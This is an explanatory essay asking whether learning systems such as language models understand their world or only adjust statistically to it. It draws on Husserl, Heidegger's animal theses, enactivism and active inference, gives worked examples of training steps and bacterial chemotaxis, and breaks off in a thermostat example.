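# Can artificial systems understand their world, or only adjust statistically to it?

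## What the question asks, and how a learning system changes

Machine learning systems, including the language models behind chatbots, get their abilities from a process that adjusts large sets of internal numbers until the outputs fit a body of data. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a system trained this way can understand anything or can only fit its data more or less well. Two fields bear on the question. One is phenomenology, the philosophical study of how things appear, and what they mean, to whoever experiences them. Edmund Husserl (1859–1938) founded it, and his one-time assistant Martin Heidegger (1889–1976) turned it towards everyday practical life. The other is the mathematics and engineering of learning systems. Researchers in both fields use words like "understanding", "surprise" and "world", often with different meanings.

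An ordinary scene helps to distinguish the meanings. A woman reading at her desk reaches for her coffee. Her arm is braced for a full cup, but the cup is empty and comes up too fast. She looks into it, remembers that she finished the coffee an hour ago, and goes to make more.

She mostly understood her situation: she knows what cups are for, what an empty one means for her morning and what to do about it. She was probably a little surprised. A third question is whether something showed up to her as something, say as her coffee, and then as a cup in need of a refill. The answer to that can change even when her understanding doesn't. If she had picked up the same cup to wash it, she would have understood her situation just as well and nothing would have surprised her, but the cup would have shown up as a dirty dish. If she were so deep in her book that her arm overshot, corrected itself and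 put the cup back without her noticing, something in her nervous system would have made a wrong prediction, yet it would be odd to say that she was surprised.

A robot arm in her place, with a controller that predicts 550 grams and a force sensor that registers 300, would also lift too fast and correct. The 250-gram difference is a *prediction error*, the measured gap between what a system predicted and the input it received. *Surprise* is the attitude of finding that things are not as one took them to be, and theories differ on whether a prediction error can amount to that. Phenomenologists have the most to say about a further question, whether anything appears to the arm as a cup.

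### What phenomenologists mean by disclosure

*Disclosure* means that things show up to someone as meaningful, rather than merely affecting her. Hot coffee warms both the cup and the hand of the woman holding it, but to her it is also a drink she was looking forward to that is still too hot. *Receptivity* is the capacity to have things show up as something, such as a drink, beyond being causally changed by them.

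Husserl started from the idea that experience is always of something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Edmund Husserl*, he took this directedness to belong to the experience itself and denied that it comes from an outside cause. Light from the cup changes both a photographic film and the woman's retina, but on Husserl's view, being caused by the cup is not enough to make either change an experience of it. He also held that one is always directed at a thing as this or that. Someone can think of Bilbao as the de facto capital of the Basque Country or as the city with Frank Gehry's Guggenheim Museum. These thoughts differ even though the city is the same.

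Experience carries expectations as well. I can think that my passport is in the drawer, and then open the drawer and see it there. Husserl called the thought "empty" and the seeing "fulfilled", though both are directed at the same passport. Even seeing is only partly fulfilled, since I see a desk as having a back and an underside although I can't see all its sides at once. *To the Things Themselves*, a chapter on the beginnings of phenomenology, describes this as a horizon. Seeing a tree brings with it further expectations about that tree, drawn from earlier experience of it and of others. What seemed evident can also turn out to be wrong, though for Husserl only further evidence can overturn it. The woman's reach fits this description, because she took the cup to have coffee in it and found that it had none when she lifted it.

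Heidegger thought this still made the matter sound too much like looking. In *Being and Time*, first published in German in 1927, Heidegger (1962) follows a hammer's purposes outwards. The hammer is for hammering, the hammering is for making something fast, that is for protection against bad weather, and the protection is for the sake of someone's shelter. The chain stops there because it has reached a being whose life all this serves, and who is not another tool. He adds that the whole comes before the parts, so that in a workshop the web of purposes is "earlier" than any single tool. In *Martin Heidegger*, the Heidegger scholar Mark Wrathall gives a similar example of someone writing at a desk. A pen that is ready for writing leads the writer to the paper, and the paper leads her to the desk and chair, until together they guide her body into the posture for writing.

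A *world*, in the phenomenological sense, is this web of purposes and relations within which things make sense to someone, rather than the sum of physical objects. An *environment* is whatever physically acts on a thing or is acted on by it, whether or not it means anything to that thing. Air pressure is in the woman's environment all morning, but it may never enter her world unless the weather gives her a headache. A stone also has an environment, though Heidegger denied that it has a world.

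The difference applies even to something as physical as weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Martin Heidegger* cite his remark that a hammer in use can be too heavy, too light or just right. Once we regard it as a mere object, those words lose their sense, and its heaviness is only a matter of gravitation. The robot's 550 grams describe heaviness in this gravitational sense. "Lighter than it should be, so I must have finished it" is a remark someone makes in the middle of a morning's work. For the same reason, Heidegger holds in *Being and Time* that picking up a hammer and using it reveals what it is, while staring at it, however sharply, does not.

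This literature calls taking something as something the *as-structure*. In the chapter *Being-in as Such*, Heidegger says that we see a table, a door, a carriage or a bridge, and that we need no sentence, spoken or thought, to do so. He rejects the account most people would give first, that we perceive a bare object and then attach a meaning to it. For him, bare staring is the derivative case, because it is what remains when understanding is gone. The account he rejects is close to a description of an image classifier, a program that takes in pixel values and outputs the label "cup". The label alone doesn't connect the cup to drinking, refilling or anybody's thirst. Correct labelling is therefore weak evidence that a machine has the as-structure, though this doesn't prove that a machine could never have it.

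People mostly notice the web when part of it breaks or is missing. Georgetown University's glossary *Some Terminology in Being and Time* gives the example of a hammer that breaks, so that its user stops and takes it explicitly as a hammer. A missing item can also draw attention to the thing it is used with, as when there is no chalk and the blackboard becomes obtrusive. Likewise, when the coffee is gone, the empty cup stands out, and so does the errand it belonged to.

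A world is held together by *care*, Heidegger's word for the structure of a being whose own existence is an issue for it. The philosopher John Haugeland called it giving a damn. According to a UC Davis course handout, care unifies three things: a person is ahead of herself, directed towards her possibilities; she is already in a world; and she is absorbed alongside others. The woman wants to get through her book, finds herself in the middle of a working morning and is busy with a cup. Moods are also part of care, since for Heidegger they disclose how things matter. Wrathall explains that in fear, things stand out as threats, as under threat or as possible protection.

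In *Being and Time*, Heidegger argues that care underlies every attitude, though he denies that this ranks the practical above the theoretical. This is his answer to the objection that a physicist who calmly weighs the cup understands it without caring about it. She has taken up a detached stance for the sake of something, and it matters to her whether the reading is right. Heidegger's evidence is careful description of human life, which readers can check against their own. It is good evidence about what human understanding is like, but much weaker evidence that nothing unlike us could have a world. Wrathall points out that Heidegger himself leaves room for non-human beings that share our way of existing.

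Strictly, he uses "disclose" for a world and the beings who have one, and "uncover" for things such as hammers. The looser use, in which "disclose" covers both, is enough for asking about machines.

### One step of statistical adjustment

A learning system has parameters, adjustable numbers that determine its output for a given input. A *loss function* measures the mismatch between the system's outputs and the data as a single number. *Statistical adjustment* means changing the parameters to reduce that number.

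Suppose a predictor receives the words "She lifted the cup, but it was" and has only two candidates for the next word, "empty" and "full". It keeps a score for each, and both scores start at 0. To get probabilities, it raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the two results. Because the scores are equal, each word has a probability of 0.5.

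The next word in the text is "empty". The *surprisal* of a word is the negative logarithm of the probability the system gave it. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, so "empty" has a surprisal of −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit. A word with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0, and a word with probability 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Engineers normally calculate the loss in the same way but with natural logarithms, which here gives −ln 0.5, or about 0.69.

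The next thing to work out is the gradient: for each parameter, how steeply the loss rises as that parameter rises. For this loss the answer is simple. The slope for the word that came is its probability minus 1, and the slope for any other word is its probability. That gives −0.5 for "empty" and +0.5 for "full". A gradient step moves every parameter against its slope, by the slope times a step size, the learning rate. With a learning rate of 1:

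| Word | Score before | Probability before | Slope | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 | 0.73 |
| full | 0 | 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0.27 |

The surprisal of "empty" in this sentence has dropped from 1 bit to 0.45. A second step on the same sentence would raise the word's probability to 0.82. If "full" came next instead, its surprisal would be 1.89 bits, and the correction would be 0.73, larger than the first correction of 0.5. The procedure consists entirely of such steps, and surprisal in it is a calculated number rather than an attitude the system holds.

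Suppose such sentences end in "empty" four times out of five. If the predictor only adjusts the two scores, its average surprisal over many sentences can fall no lower than 0.72 bits, which it reaches by giving "empty" a probability of 0.8. The predictor can reduce it further only by using information that distinguishes the cases, such as an earlier sentence in which somebody finished the coffee.

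Real language models do use such things. They compute their scores from the preceding text using billions of parameters, or weights, rather than storing each score as a separate parameter. Training finds the slope for every weight by working backwards through the computation with the chain rule of calculus. Because the model uses the same weights for every sentence, a correction on one sentence about a cup also changes its predictions for others, sometimes for the worse.

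Most current language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's list, in proportions that the layer computes from the tokens. Through attention, a remark about finishing the coffee can raise the score of "empty" three paragraphs later.

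In *self-supervised training*, the correct answers come from the data themselves, so nobody has to label them. The model predicts the next token of an existing text, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual token. *Reinforcement learning* replaces the recorded answer with a reward. The model produces an output, a human rater or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Reward can therefore favour a solution that appears nowhere in the data, whereas a model that only predicts text gets its targets from what people wrote.

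After training, developers usually keep the weights fixed, and a deployed model adapts only within its context, the text it is currently processing. If a user tells a chatbot that "cup" will now stand for "hammer", it will mostly keep to the convention, because the instruction is part of the text from which it computes each next word. The instruction changes the model's activations, the temporary numbers inside one run of the computation. A new conversation starts without the convention, unless software has saved a note of it and adds the note to the new context. So "the model learned from its mistake" can mean a lasting change to the weights or a correction that lasts only for that conversation. Ordinary use also involves no loss. If a user types the word that the model rated least likely, the standard set-up doesn't compute the word's surprisal or adjust any weights in response.

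### Three senses of understanding

"Does it understand?" can mean at least three things. *Thin understanding* is reliable competence across a wide range of cases, including new ones. *Representational understanding* is having a usable model of what lies behind the data. A *representation* is an internal state that stands for something, guides behaviour accordingly and can be wrong about it. A *world model* is a machine's internal structure that stands for the states and rules behind its data. *Thick understanding* is having a world and being someone to whom it matters.

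A chess program has thin understanding of the game if it plays well from positions it has never encountered. It has representational understanding if something inside it represents where the pieces are and what they can do, and its choice of move depends on that representation. It would have thick understanding only if the game mattered to it, as it does to a player who dreads losing to her brother.

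"World" has a different meaning in "world model" than in phenomenology. A perfect internal model of a chessboard is not by itself a world in the phenomenological sense, because the model could be complete without anything mattering to anyone.

Heidegger's definition does not separate these senses cleanly. He defines understanding as "projection onto possibilities", which Wrathall illustrates with chess. Someone with a minimal understanding knows how each piece may move, while someone with a richer one sees how a capture might weaken the pawn structure. A chess program handles possibilities of this kind. Interpreters also disagree about what the definition means. Hubert Dreyfus, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that understanding a hammer in the most basic way means knowing how to hammer, which sounds much like thin understanding. Others, including Wrathall, answer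 that skill is only the best example of understanding, and that its core is seeing things in terms of what is possible. Both readings leave open the possibility that a machine could understand. If anything rules this out, it is Heidegger's claim that understanding never occurs without mood, and so never without things mattering.

Many phenomenologists would reject a ranking of the three senses that puts thick understanding at the top and a world model somewhere below it. Husserl denied that perception works through inner representations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that resemblance does not make one thing a picture of another (the matches in a box resemble one another, but none of them depicts the rest). A picture works as a picture only for someone who takes it as one. If seeing a cup meant having an inner picture of it, someone inside would have to look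 at that picture, and would need a further picture to do so, and so on without end.

I think this argument is strong against inner pictures but much weaker against representation as defined above, which requires only that a state guide behaviour and be capable of error, with no need for an inner viewer. A representation in this sense may therefore have no subject for whom it is a representation, and a phenomenologist would object that such a subject is missing.

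### What "only statistical" leaves open

It is fair to describe a language model's training as "only doing statistics". People often use this description to dismiss the model's abilities, but training can produce very different results.

A system that learns to add two whole numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 possible pairs to learn, counting 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 separately. One setting of its weights might amount to a table of 10,000 answers, and another to a procedure that adds digits and carries. Both settings get all 10,000 sums right, so the loss on those sums does not distinguish them. For 347 + 585, however, the procedure gives 932, while the table has no entry. In both cases, it is true that the system only adjusted its weights to lower a loss. Finding out which setting training produced requires testing the system on new sums or examining its internal workings.

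So the remark has no bearing on thin understanding, which can be tested directly, and whether a particular system has representational understanding remains an empirical question. The remark still has some value as evidence. If a shortcut lowers the loss as much as a real model of the situation would, the loss doesn't favour the model, and which of the two the system learns depends on its *inductive bias*, the kinds of pattern it tends to extend when its data leave several possibilities open. Someone who suspects a shortcut therefore has good reason to look for one.

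The remark seems strongest when applied to thick understanding. A high loss matters to the developers, who chose the loss function and pay for the computing, but in the worked step above, nothing made 1 bit worse than 0.45 bits for the predictor itself. I find this a serious argument, but it would apply just as well to a machine that ran on hand-written rules and used no statistics. It depends on the claim that nothing matters to the machine, and that claim needs its own defence. A defender of machines can reply that natural selection also adjusted organisms blindly, with nothing at stake for the process, and still produced creatures with plenty at stake. The reply is right that a process need not care in order to produce a being that cares. But selection worked on bodies that could starve, and a next-word predictor has no obvious counterpart to that.

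## A chair, a stone, a lizard and a bacterium: what has a world?

In *Being-in-the-World in General as the Basic State of Dasein*, a chapter of *Being and Time*, Heidegger argues that a chair cannot touch a wall, even when no gap remains between them, because the chair cannot encounter the wall. The chair is in the room as water is in a glass, which means only that it has a position there. A person in the room has a position too, but she is also in the room in the sense that she knows her way around and has things to do there. Heidegger connects this second sense of "in" with an old German verb for dwelling.

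He allows that we can, within limits, regard people as mere objects with positions. We do this when we set a lift's weight limit. But we have to ignore how people live to see them this way, whereas the chair has no way of living to ignore.

This isn't very convincing as a claim about the word "touch", since carpenters correctly say that chairs touch walls. The example does separate two relations that share a word, but it gives no way to tell which things stand in the second relation, and a chair is an easy case.

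### The lizard on its rock and the bee at its honey

Animals are a harder case, and Heidegger (1995) discusses them at length in *The Fundamental Concepts of Metaphysics*, a lecture course from 1929–30. His three theses are that the stone is worldless, the animal is poor in world, and man is world-forming.

A stone on a path presses on the earth but does not touch it in Heidegger's strict sense. If we throw it into a meadow, it lies wherever it falls. Nothing around it is accessible to it. Heidegger adds that this is not a defect, because only something that could have had a world can be deprived of one.

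Unlike a nearby stone warmed by the same sun, a lizard basking on a rock went there for the warmth, and if we move it, it starts looking for its rock again. Still, Heidegger doubts that the lizard experiences the rock as a rock, since it could never ask what minerals are in it. He suggests that when we say the lizard is lying on a rock, we cross out the word "rock" to show that something is there for the lizard, but not as a rock. Similarly, a blade of grass is only a path to food for a beetle.

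Heidegger's main evidence comes from experiments on bees. Experimenters set a bee in front of a bowl holding more honey than it could drink. After a while the bee stopped drinking and flew off. But when they cut away a bee's abdomen while it was drinking, it went on drinking and the honey ran out behind. Heidegger concludes that the bee recognised neither the remaining honey nor the loss of its abdomen. Satiation normally stops a bee from drinking, and without an abdomen it can't register satiation.

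He also describes how bees find their way home. A bee that flies out with the sun behind it to the left, at 30 degrees, flies back with the sun in front of it to the right, at the same angle. In one experiment, researchers shut a bee in a dark box at its feeding place for a few hours, then released it. It set off at the old angle to the sun, so its course was wrong by as much as the sun had moved. After flying the usual distance to the hive, it stopped and began to search.

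Heidegger calls this condition *captivation*. An animal's drives open it to whatever sets them off or redirects them, and it is so absorbed in these things that it never takes them as anything. When the bee stops drinking, another drive takes over and sends it home. Many female insects eat the male after mating, and Heidegger reads this the same way. To the female, the male is first a mate and then prey, but never simply another living creature.

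### Which premises has Heidegger shown?

His argument needs five premises:

1. To have a world is to have access to things *as* the things they are ("as such", in Heidegger's phrase).
2. A stone has no access to anything.
3. An animal has access to some of the things around it.
4. An animal never has access to anything as such.
5. Human beings do have access to things as such.

It follows that stones and animals both lack a world, though in different ways, and that of the three only human beings have one.

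Heidegger stipulates premise 1, and whether the lizard has a world depends on how the premise is worded. He first defines a world, provisionally, as whatever beings are accessible to something, and says that the lizard has a world by this definition. He later adds that the beings must be accessible "as such", and by that definition the lizard has no world. It is legitimate to improve a definition during an inquiry, but no fact about lizards has changed, so someone who prefers the earlier definition can accept all his observations and still say that lizards have worlds. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll, whose work Heidegger discusses, held a similar view. He thought every animal has its own *Umwelt*, or surrounding world, made up of whatever the animal can sense and act on.

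Premises 2 and 3 rest on the ordinary observation that a displaced stone stays put and a displaced lizard searches. "Access" is a fair name for this difference, but it doesn't explain it.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4, and the bee experiments support it less than Heidegger thinks. The cut abdomen shows that the bee stops drinking because of a signal from its body, not because it inspects the bowl. But people with Prader–Willi syndrome, a genetic condition that disrupts the feeling of fullness, also go on eating long after others would stop, and they know that the food in front of them is food. So a creature can recognise something and still depend on a bodily signal to stop consuming it. The sun experiment is now weaker evidence too, because Karl von Frisch and Martin Lindauer later found that bees do correct for the sun's movement across the day.

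Heidegger also says that a bee can't know anything about the number of stamens in a flower. Marie Dacke and Mandyam Srinivasan (2008) trained honeybees to find food after a set number of landmarks in a tunnel, and the bees succeeded with numbers up to four. Olli Loukola and colleagues (2017) let bumblebees watch another bee roll the farthest of three balls to a target for a reward. On their own turn, the watchers mostly used the nearest ball, and they could also use a ball of a different colour. It's hard to describe this as one fixed drive followed by another.

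A defender could reply that counting and improvising are only more flexible kinds of captivation. That may be true, but then it becomes unclear what a bee could do that would count against premise 4, and the premise starts to look like another stipulation. The argument also generalises from bees to all animals. Heidegger picks insects partly because their behaviour is less like ours than that of the higher animals. That makes the contrast with humans clearer, but it also makes insects a worse sample of animals in general.

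Heidegger supports premise 5 by describing everyday experience, in the way the coffee cup illustrated. Jacques Derrida doubted that such description establishes as much as Heidegger wants. In *The Animal That Therefore I Am*, drawn from 1997 lectures, Derrida asks whether people ever have access to things purely as such, free of their own needs and projects. If they don't, the human "as" may differ from the lizard's in range and flexibility but not in kind.

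Derrida's better-known complaint, which he had already made in *Of Spirit* (1987), concerns the word "poor". Heidegger insists that the word implies no ranking. He says that a falcon sees better than we do, a dog has a better nose, an amoeba is as complete in its way as an elephant, and human beings can sink lower than any animal. Derrida answers that "poor in world" still takes human existence as the standard. This seems fair, since *Being and Time* had already said that we can define life only "in a privative manner", by starting from our own way of being and subtracting. Derrida also objects to talk of "the animal" in the singular, because it treats a bee and a chimpanzee as if they shared one condition.

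Heidegger anticipated part of this. He considers the objection that an animal could be deprived of a world only if it knew something of one, so its poverty may exist only in our comparison. If that objection holds, he admits, we would have to give up the thesis altogether. Neither his doubts nor Derrida's show that a machine has a world, but they do remove one quick way of denying it, which is to assume that a sharp line separates human beings from everything else.

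### Is a learning system a stone, a tool or something else?

A language model is not much like a stone, because its inner states steer its output. Its activations can encode that the coffee is finished, for example, and the next word depends on them. A stone in the sun also has an inner state, its temperature, which varies with its surroundings, but the temperature doesn't steer anything the stone does.

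The lizard's search also doesn't separate animals from machines. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charging dock when its battery runs low, and if someone carries it into another room, it searches for the dock again. On the evidence Heidegger gives for premise 3, the robot should have access to its dock. Anyone who finds that absurd has to say how the lizard's search differs from the robot's, and the obvious candidate is that the lizard needs the warmth for itself.

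"Tool" fits better in one respect, since people build these systems for their own purposes. Heidegger contrasts ready-made equipment, which follows a prescription, with an organism, which regulates itself. A hammer or a clock easily fits his description of equipment. A trained network fits it less well, because its developers prescribe a loss function and data but often don't know which rule the training has produced. The network doesn't set the rule for its own sake either. So "a third kind" is probably the most accurate answer, because the network is made to serve other people's ends but has inner states that track things and guide its behaviour.

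Calling it a third kind leaves open whether anything shows up to it. Heidegger's reason for excluding the bee doesn't apply well to a chatbot. He thought the bee was locked into its drives, but a chatbot can discuss the same cup as a dirty dish, a trophy or a unit of measurement, and switch between them on request. It is far more flexible in this way than a bee. But it seems to have no concerns of its own that could involve cups, and a creature much simpler than a bee may be better off in having concerns of its own.

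### How a bacterium swims towards sugar

*Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, is about two thousandths of a millimetre long. It steers by comparing the concentration of a chemical now with the concentration a moment ago. The process works roughly like this:

1. Motors in the cell wall turn the flagella, which are long thin filaments, anticlockwise. The filaments form a bundle, and the cell swims fairly straight for about a second. Biologists call this a run.
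2. Some of the motors then switch to clockwise. The bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second, after which it sets off in a new and largely random direction.
3. Inside the cell, an enzyme called CheA attaches phosphate to a small protein, CheY. In this form CheY binds to the motors and makes a clockwise turn, and so a tumble, more likely.
4. When more sugar reaches the receptors on the cell's surface, they suppress CheA. Less CheY carries phosphate, the motors keep turning anticlockwise, and the run lasts longer.
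5. Over the next few seconds other enzymes add small chemical tags, methyl groups, to the receptors. This restores the usual rate of tumbling even if the sugar stays high. Only a further rise will lengthen the run again.

The cell travels further when the sugar concentration is rising and picks a new direction at random when it isn't, so it never steers towards the sugar. If it swims at 20 micrometres per second, and its runs last 1.5 seconds towards the sugar and 1 second away from it, one run each way takes it 30 micrometres forwards and 20 back, a net gain of 10. The methyl tags act as a memory that lasts a few seconds.

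So far this is chemistry, and the CheY protein has no interest in sugar. The philosophical claim comes from *enactivism*, the view that cognition is the activity by which a living body makes sense of its surroundings. The biologist Francisco Varela, one of its founders, argued in the 1990s that sucrose is food only in relation to a cell that uses it to keep itself going, and that nothing in its chemistry makes it food. Evan Thompson develops the example in *Mind in Life* (2007), arguing that the sugar molecules are part of the physical surroundings whether or not there is a cell, but are food only because there is one.

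The argument rests on three properties of living things. The first is *autopoiesis* ("self-production"), a term Varela and Humberto Maturana coined in the early 1970s for a network of processes that makes its own components, including the boundary that holds it together. A cell's metabolism, for example, builds the membrane that keeps the metabolism from leaking away. Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out in 2005 that autopoiesis alone can't make anything better or worse for a cell, since a cell either produces itself or doesn't. He added *adaptivity*, the capacity to detect that one's state is drifting towards the limits of survival and act to reverse the drift. The third property is *precariousness*, which means that the parts would decay if the whole stopped working, so a cell has to keep remaking itself, unlike a stone, which can last without doing anything.

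With these in place, more sugar is better for the cell than less, in a way that a lower loss was not better for the next-word predictor. This is the enactivists' strongest point, because it explains how purposes could arise in nature without anyone supplying them.

This may not make sugar *mean* food to the bacterium. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that mutant *E. coli* unable to metabolise galactose, a sugar, still swam towards it. The receptors respond to a molecule's shape, not directly to its value as nourishment. Heidegger's bee is a similar case, because something other than the honey's use to the bee controls its drinking. Enactivists can point to other bacteria, which steer by their own energy levels. Matthew Egbert, Xabier Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010) simulated a cell of this kind and found that it could reach resources without a dedicated sensor for them. Steering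 is tied much more closely to survival in such cells than in Adler's mutants, which follow galactose because doing so benefited their ancestors.

Even the tighter link is not enough for disclosure. Water is good for a houseplant and drought is bad for it, but nothing shows up to the plant as anything. The bacterium has a stake in what happens to it, which is part of what Heidegger meant by care, but nobody has shown that it can take sugar as food, or as something else on another occasion.

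### Would a machine that had to maintain itself qualify?

None of the three properties requires carbon, so a machine could in principle have them. Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio (2019) proposed a step toward such a machine in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*. *Homeostasis* is the regulation of a body's internal conditions within the limits it can survive. Engineers usually make robots tough, but Man and Damasio suggested making them vulnerable, out of soft materials full of sensors, so that damage would register throughout the body and the robot would have to look after itself. They expected that such a robot could develop something like feelings, because information about the outside would bear on its own condition.

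Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven tried a small version in software in *Need is all you need* (2022). They trained networks to classify images of handwritten digits or clothing. Each network's classifications affected its own artificial neurons and changed how fast it could learn, so a mistake could damage its ability to recover from mistakes. When the researchers changed which labels went with which images during training, these vulnerable networks adapted better than ordinary ones, and their advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest.

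This is a real effect on learning, and it resembles adaptivity, since the network's outputs help regulate a state on which its future working depends. But it has little to do with autopoiesis or precariousness. The learning rate is a number in a program, the hardware stays intact whatever that number is, and the researchers can restore the network from a copy. A flat battery doesn't make the vacuum cleaner precarious either, because its wheels and circuits can sit in a cupboard for years without falling apart.

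Being able to switch a machine off and on again doesn't show that it has nothing at stake. Microbiologists keep bacteria in freezers for years with their metabolism halted and then revive them, and few people would conclude that the bacteria had nothing at stake. It is better to compare cells and machines while they are active. An active cell has to keep rebuilding its parts or die, while a running computer only has to stay plugged in, and technicians maintain it. A robot that made its own replacement parts from scrap, and broke down for good if it failed to find any, would be much closer to the cell. On the enactivists' own terms, it would be hard to deny that scrap mattered to it. If it found the scrap using only a receptor and a run-and-tumble routine, it would have exactly as much of a world as a bacterium has.

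### Does everything that persists predict?

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues connect life with learning in a more general way. Their *free energy principle* starts from the observation that anything that continues to exist stays within a limited range of states. A fish stays in water, and a human body stays near 37 degrees. One can therefore build a probabilistic model in which those states are likely and all others unlikely, and describe the thing as keeping its surprisal low. *Active inference* is the accompanying account of perception and action. The textbook *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, as quoted in an article about it, describes two ways a creature can close a gap between its model and the world. It can change its mind to fit the world, or change the world to fit the model.

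*Free energy* is a quantity that can never be lower than the surprisal:

F = −log₂ p(o) + D(q ‖ p(s | o))

Here o is what the sensors register, s is the hidden state of the surroundings, and q is the system's current estimate of that state. D measures how far q is from the best estimate given the evidence. It is 0 when the two agree and positive otherwise.

Suppose a model of a cell gives a probability of 0.9 to sugar being plentiful, and the cell's sensor is right nine times out of ten. The sensor now reads "low", a reading to which the model had given a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

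| Stage | Reading | Estimated chance that sugar is plentiful | Surprisal (bits) | Free energy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before updating | low | 0.90 | 2.47 | 3.00 |
| After updating the estimate | low | 0.50 | 2.47 | 2.47 |
| After swimming to a richer place and updating | high | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Updating the estimate, which corresponds to perception, can lower free energy only as far as the surprisal. To lower the surprisal itself, the cell has to move. The same mathematics thus describes the bacterium's swimming and the predictor's training step, which seems to connect statistical adjustment with having a stake in something.

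The trouble is that the theory also applies to so much else. According to *Mapping Husserlian phenomenology onto active inference* (2022), it can model "anything that persists" as a coherent thing over some length of time. *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness* defines the condition as having a *Markov blanket*, a statistical boundary through which all influence between inside and outside has to pass. Anything with one "can be cast as performing" an elementary form of inference. A stone seems to qualify along with a cell, since it has a surface where the cell has a membrane, and it lasts longer.

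The stone "can be cast as" predicting its surroundings, but that description may be mathematically sound even if the stone makes no predictions. Physicists can likewise describe the path of a thrown ball as the one that makes a quantity called action stationary, and nobody infers that the ball compared several paths and chose one. If such a description were enough for having a world, the chair would have one too, and the word "world" would no longer distinguish some things from others.

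Friston's school answers that generative models differ. (A *generative model* is a model of how hidden causes produce what the sensors register.) *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness* singles out those that include the consequences of the system's own actions. *A tale of two densities* goes further and treats an organism's generative model as a control system that selects actions to keep the organism within its bounds. This excludes the stone by bringing back regulation for the sake of survival, which Di Paolo had asked for. Some enactivists say that the equations still don't capture how an agent, rather than its surroundings, initiates the exchange between them. *What active inference still can't do* (2025) argues that active inference also fails to explain how a mind finds what is relevant.

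### Can a passively trained model have meaning?

In *Generating meaning* (2024), two of the theory's leading defenders, Friston and Andy Clark, joined the neuroscientist Giovanni Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues in applying it to systems like chatbots. They accept that brains and generative AI both learn predictive models, but think the two differ in how they get their models and what they do with them. An animal has to predict what will happen when it moves, and finds out at once whether it was right, whereas a language model learns from data that others have collected. They claim that intervening on the world, and so constantly testing one's best models, is essential to genuine understanding.

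*Predictive Minds* (2023) discusses Pezzulo's work but draws the line elsewhere. It treats language models as atypical active-inference agents, because their outputs are actions of a sort and change the world. On this view, the models mostly lack a tight loop that brings the effects of those actions back to them, which would make the gap an engineering problem. Reinforcement learning closes part of the gap, because the model's own outputs determine the feedback it receives.

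Pezzulo and his co-authors have since put more emphasis on survival and development. In *Shared worlds, shared minds*, Pezzulo, Parr and Friston stress that organisms learn while they survive. Nearly every sensation follows one of the creature's own actions, even if only an eye movement. In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that developers now often follow passive training with a more interactive stage, but note that this stage is usually far shorter. They add that children learn to handle cups before they learn the word, whereas many robot systems start from a language model and have vision and movement attached afterwards. A person asked to pass a cup carefully because it is fragile can draw on years of reaching for, gripping and dropping things.

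Some of the evidence Pezzulo and colleagues cite complicates the case. They describe an experiment in which *C. elegans*, a worm with fewer than 400 neurons, was held still in a tiny chamber. Activity in 109 of its neurons still cycled through patterns that matched seven kinds of movement, such as crawling forwards, reversing and turning. They interpret this as a minimal, largely pre-existing model of the worm's own repertoire rather than of the outside world. They also report that in mammals some of the brain's machinery for navigation is active before the animal has explored anywhere, and that action then calibrates it. If so, an individual animal starts with considerable knowledge that it didn't learn by acting. That knowledge came from its ancestors' dealings with the world, much as a language model's came from those of the people who wrote its training text.

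The word "grounded" seems to cover two claims, one about information and one about stakes. The first is that an agent that pushes things can learn which events cause which, while a spectator may learn only which go together. Someone who has only watched a barometer might think that a falling needle brings the storm, and could find out otherwise by moving the needle. This is a good reason to expect gaps in passively trained models, but text also contains reports of other people's experiments, so the gaps may be smaller, and testing can find them. The second claim is that a grounded agent must have something to lose, which information can't provide. A warehouse robot could learn a great deal about causes by dropping parcels and still have nothing to lose. *E. coli* can lose its life, even though its memory of the sugar lasts only a few seconds.

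## Rusting iron and a thermostat: when is a response about something?

A bare iron nail rusts in damp air and stays bright in dry air. In clean air, rusting starts at roughly 60 per cent relative humidity, so a box of old nails is decent evidence of whether a shed has been damp. But nobody thinks that a nail takes the air to be damp.

The American philosopher Robert Brandom takes from Wilfrid Sellars (1912–1989) the problem of what makes a response a report about something. In *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, he compares rusting iron, a parrot that has learned to say "That's red" when it sees something red, and a thermostat that turns on the furnace when the temperature drops to 60 degrees Fahrenheit. Each responds to one kind of circumstance and not to another. A person who looks at a ball and says that it is red does this too, but she is also reporting something about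 the ball. Brandom calls it easy but uninformative to say that she is aware and the others aren't, because "aware" here only means that she understands her response, and that understanding is what needs explaining.

Philosophers say that a thought or sentence has *intentionality* when it is about something, and they call what it conveys about that thing its *content*. A state with content can be wrong, as when someone believes that a dry shed is damp. But a nail that rusts in a dry shed because somebody splashed it with salt water hasn't made a mistake about the air.

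### A lamp beside the thermostat

The thermostat is a harder case than the nail, because it seems able to go wrong. Suppose its dial is set to 20°C. To avoid constant switching, it turns the heating on when its sensor reads below 19.5°C and off when the sensor reads above 20.5°C. Then someone puts a lamp beside it, which warms the air around the sensor by 4 degrees.

| Situation | Room (°C) | Sensor (°C) | Heating |
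|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp off | 18 | 18 | on |
| Lamp just switched on | 18 | 22 | off |
| Some hours later | 15 | 19 | on |

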